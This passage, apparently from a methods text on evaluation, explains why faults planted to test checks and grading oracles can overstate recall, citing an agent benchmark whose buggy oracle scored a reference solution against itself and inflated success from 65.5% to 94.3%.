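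All three misses came from the same variant, which hid an internal crash. The check for such crashes recorded "not applicable" because the defect had removed the condition that triggers it. A consistency check can fail in the same way if a broken sensor causes the reference to give no output. A summary by kind of defect would also hide these misses, because the checks caught at least one variant of each of the seven kinds.

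The defect that leaves the database changed was copied from a real one. The original oracle returned the correct verdict but left the reference solution's database in place of the agent's. Chen's own program then scored each episode again, so it compared the reference solution with itself and recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the success rate was 65.5%, and a different agent scored highest.

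#### Why planted faults may be easier to catch

The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted faults, but they may not catch 95% of real ones. Chen warns that the figure applies only to this set of defects, all of which the author wrote. People tend to plant faults they can imagine, and they often design the checks with the same faults in mind. The 57 combinations also come from only 21 variants, so they amount to far fewer than 57 separate tests.

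Planted errors can also overstate the share of errors that a consistency check catches. Suppose a team takes heart strips that the predictor classified correctly and reverses its output. The check will raise an alarm whenever the reference is right, which is on 94.7% of those strips. But the check catches only 60% of the predictor's real errors, because these tend to occur on strips that the reference also gets wrong. Errors planted at random are independent of the reference's errors, so the team can't use them to find out whether the predictor's real errors are independent too.

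Planted faults may also be larger than the real ones, which makes the estimated recall too high. In the earlier driving example, with a tolerance of 3.9 metres, a team that planted only 6-metre errors would report a recall of 96%. If half of the real errors were 1.5 metres, 30% were 3 metres and 20% were 6 metres, the recall on the real errors would be 27%.

The test is more realistic if teams plant the faults before the two systems' paths divide, vary their size, and have someone who did not write the check choose them. Real errors from past incidents and from audits of agreeing cases are the best examples to copy, since the check has already missed at least some of them. The test still gives a separate catch rate for each kind of fault. To combine these into an overall recall, the team needs labels from a random sample to estimate how common each kind is in use.
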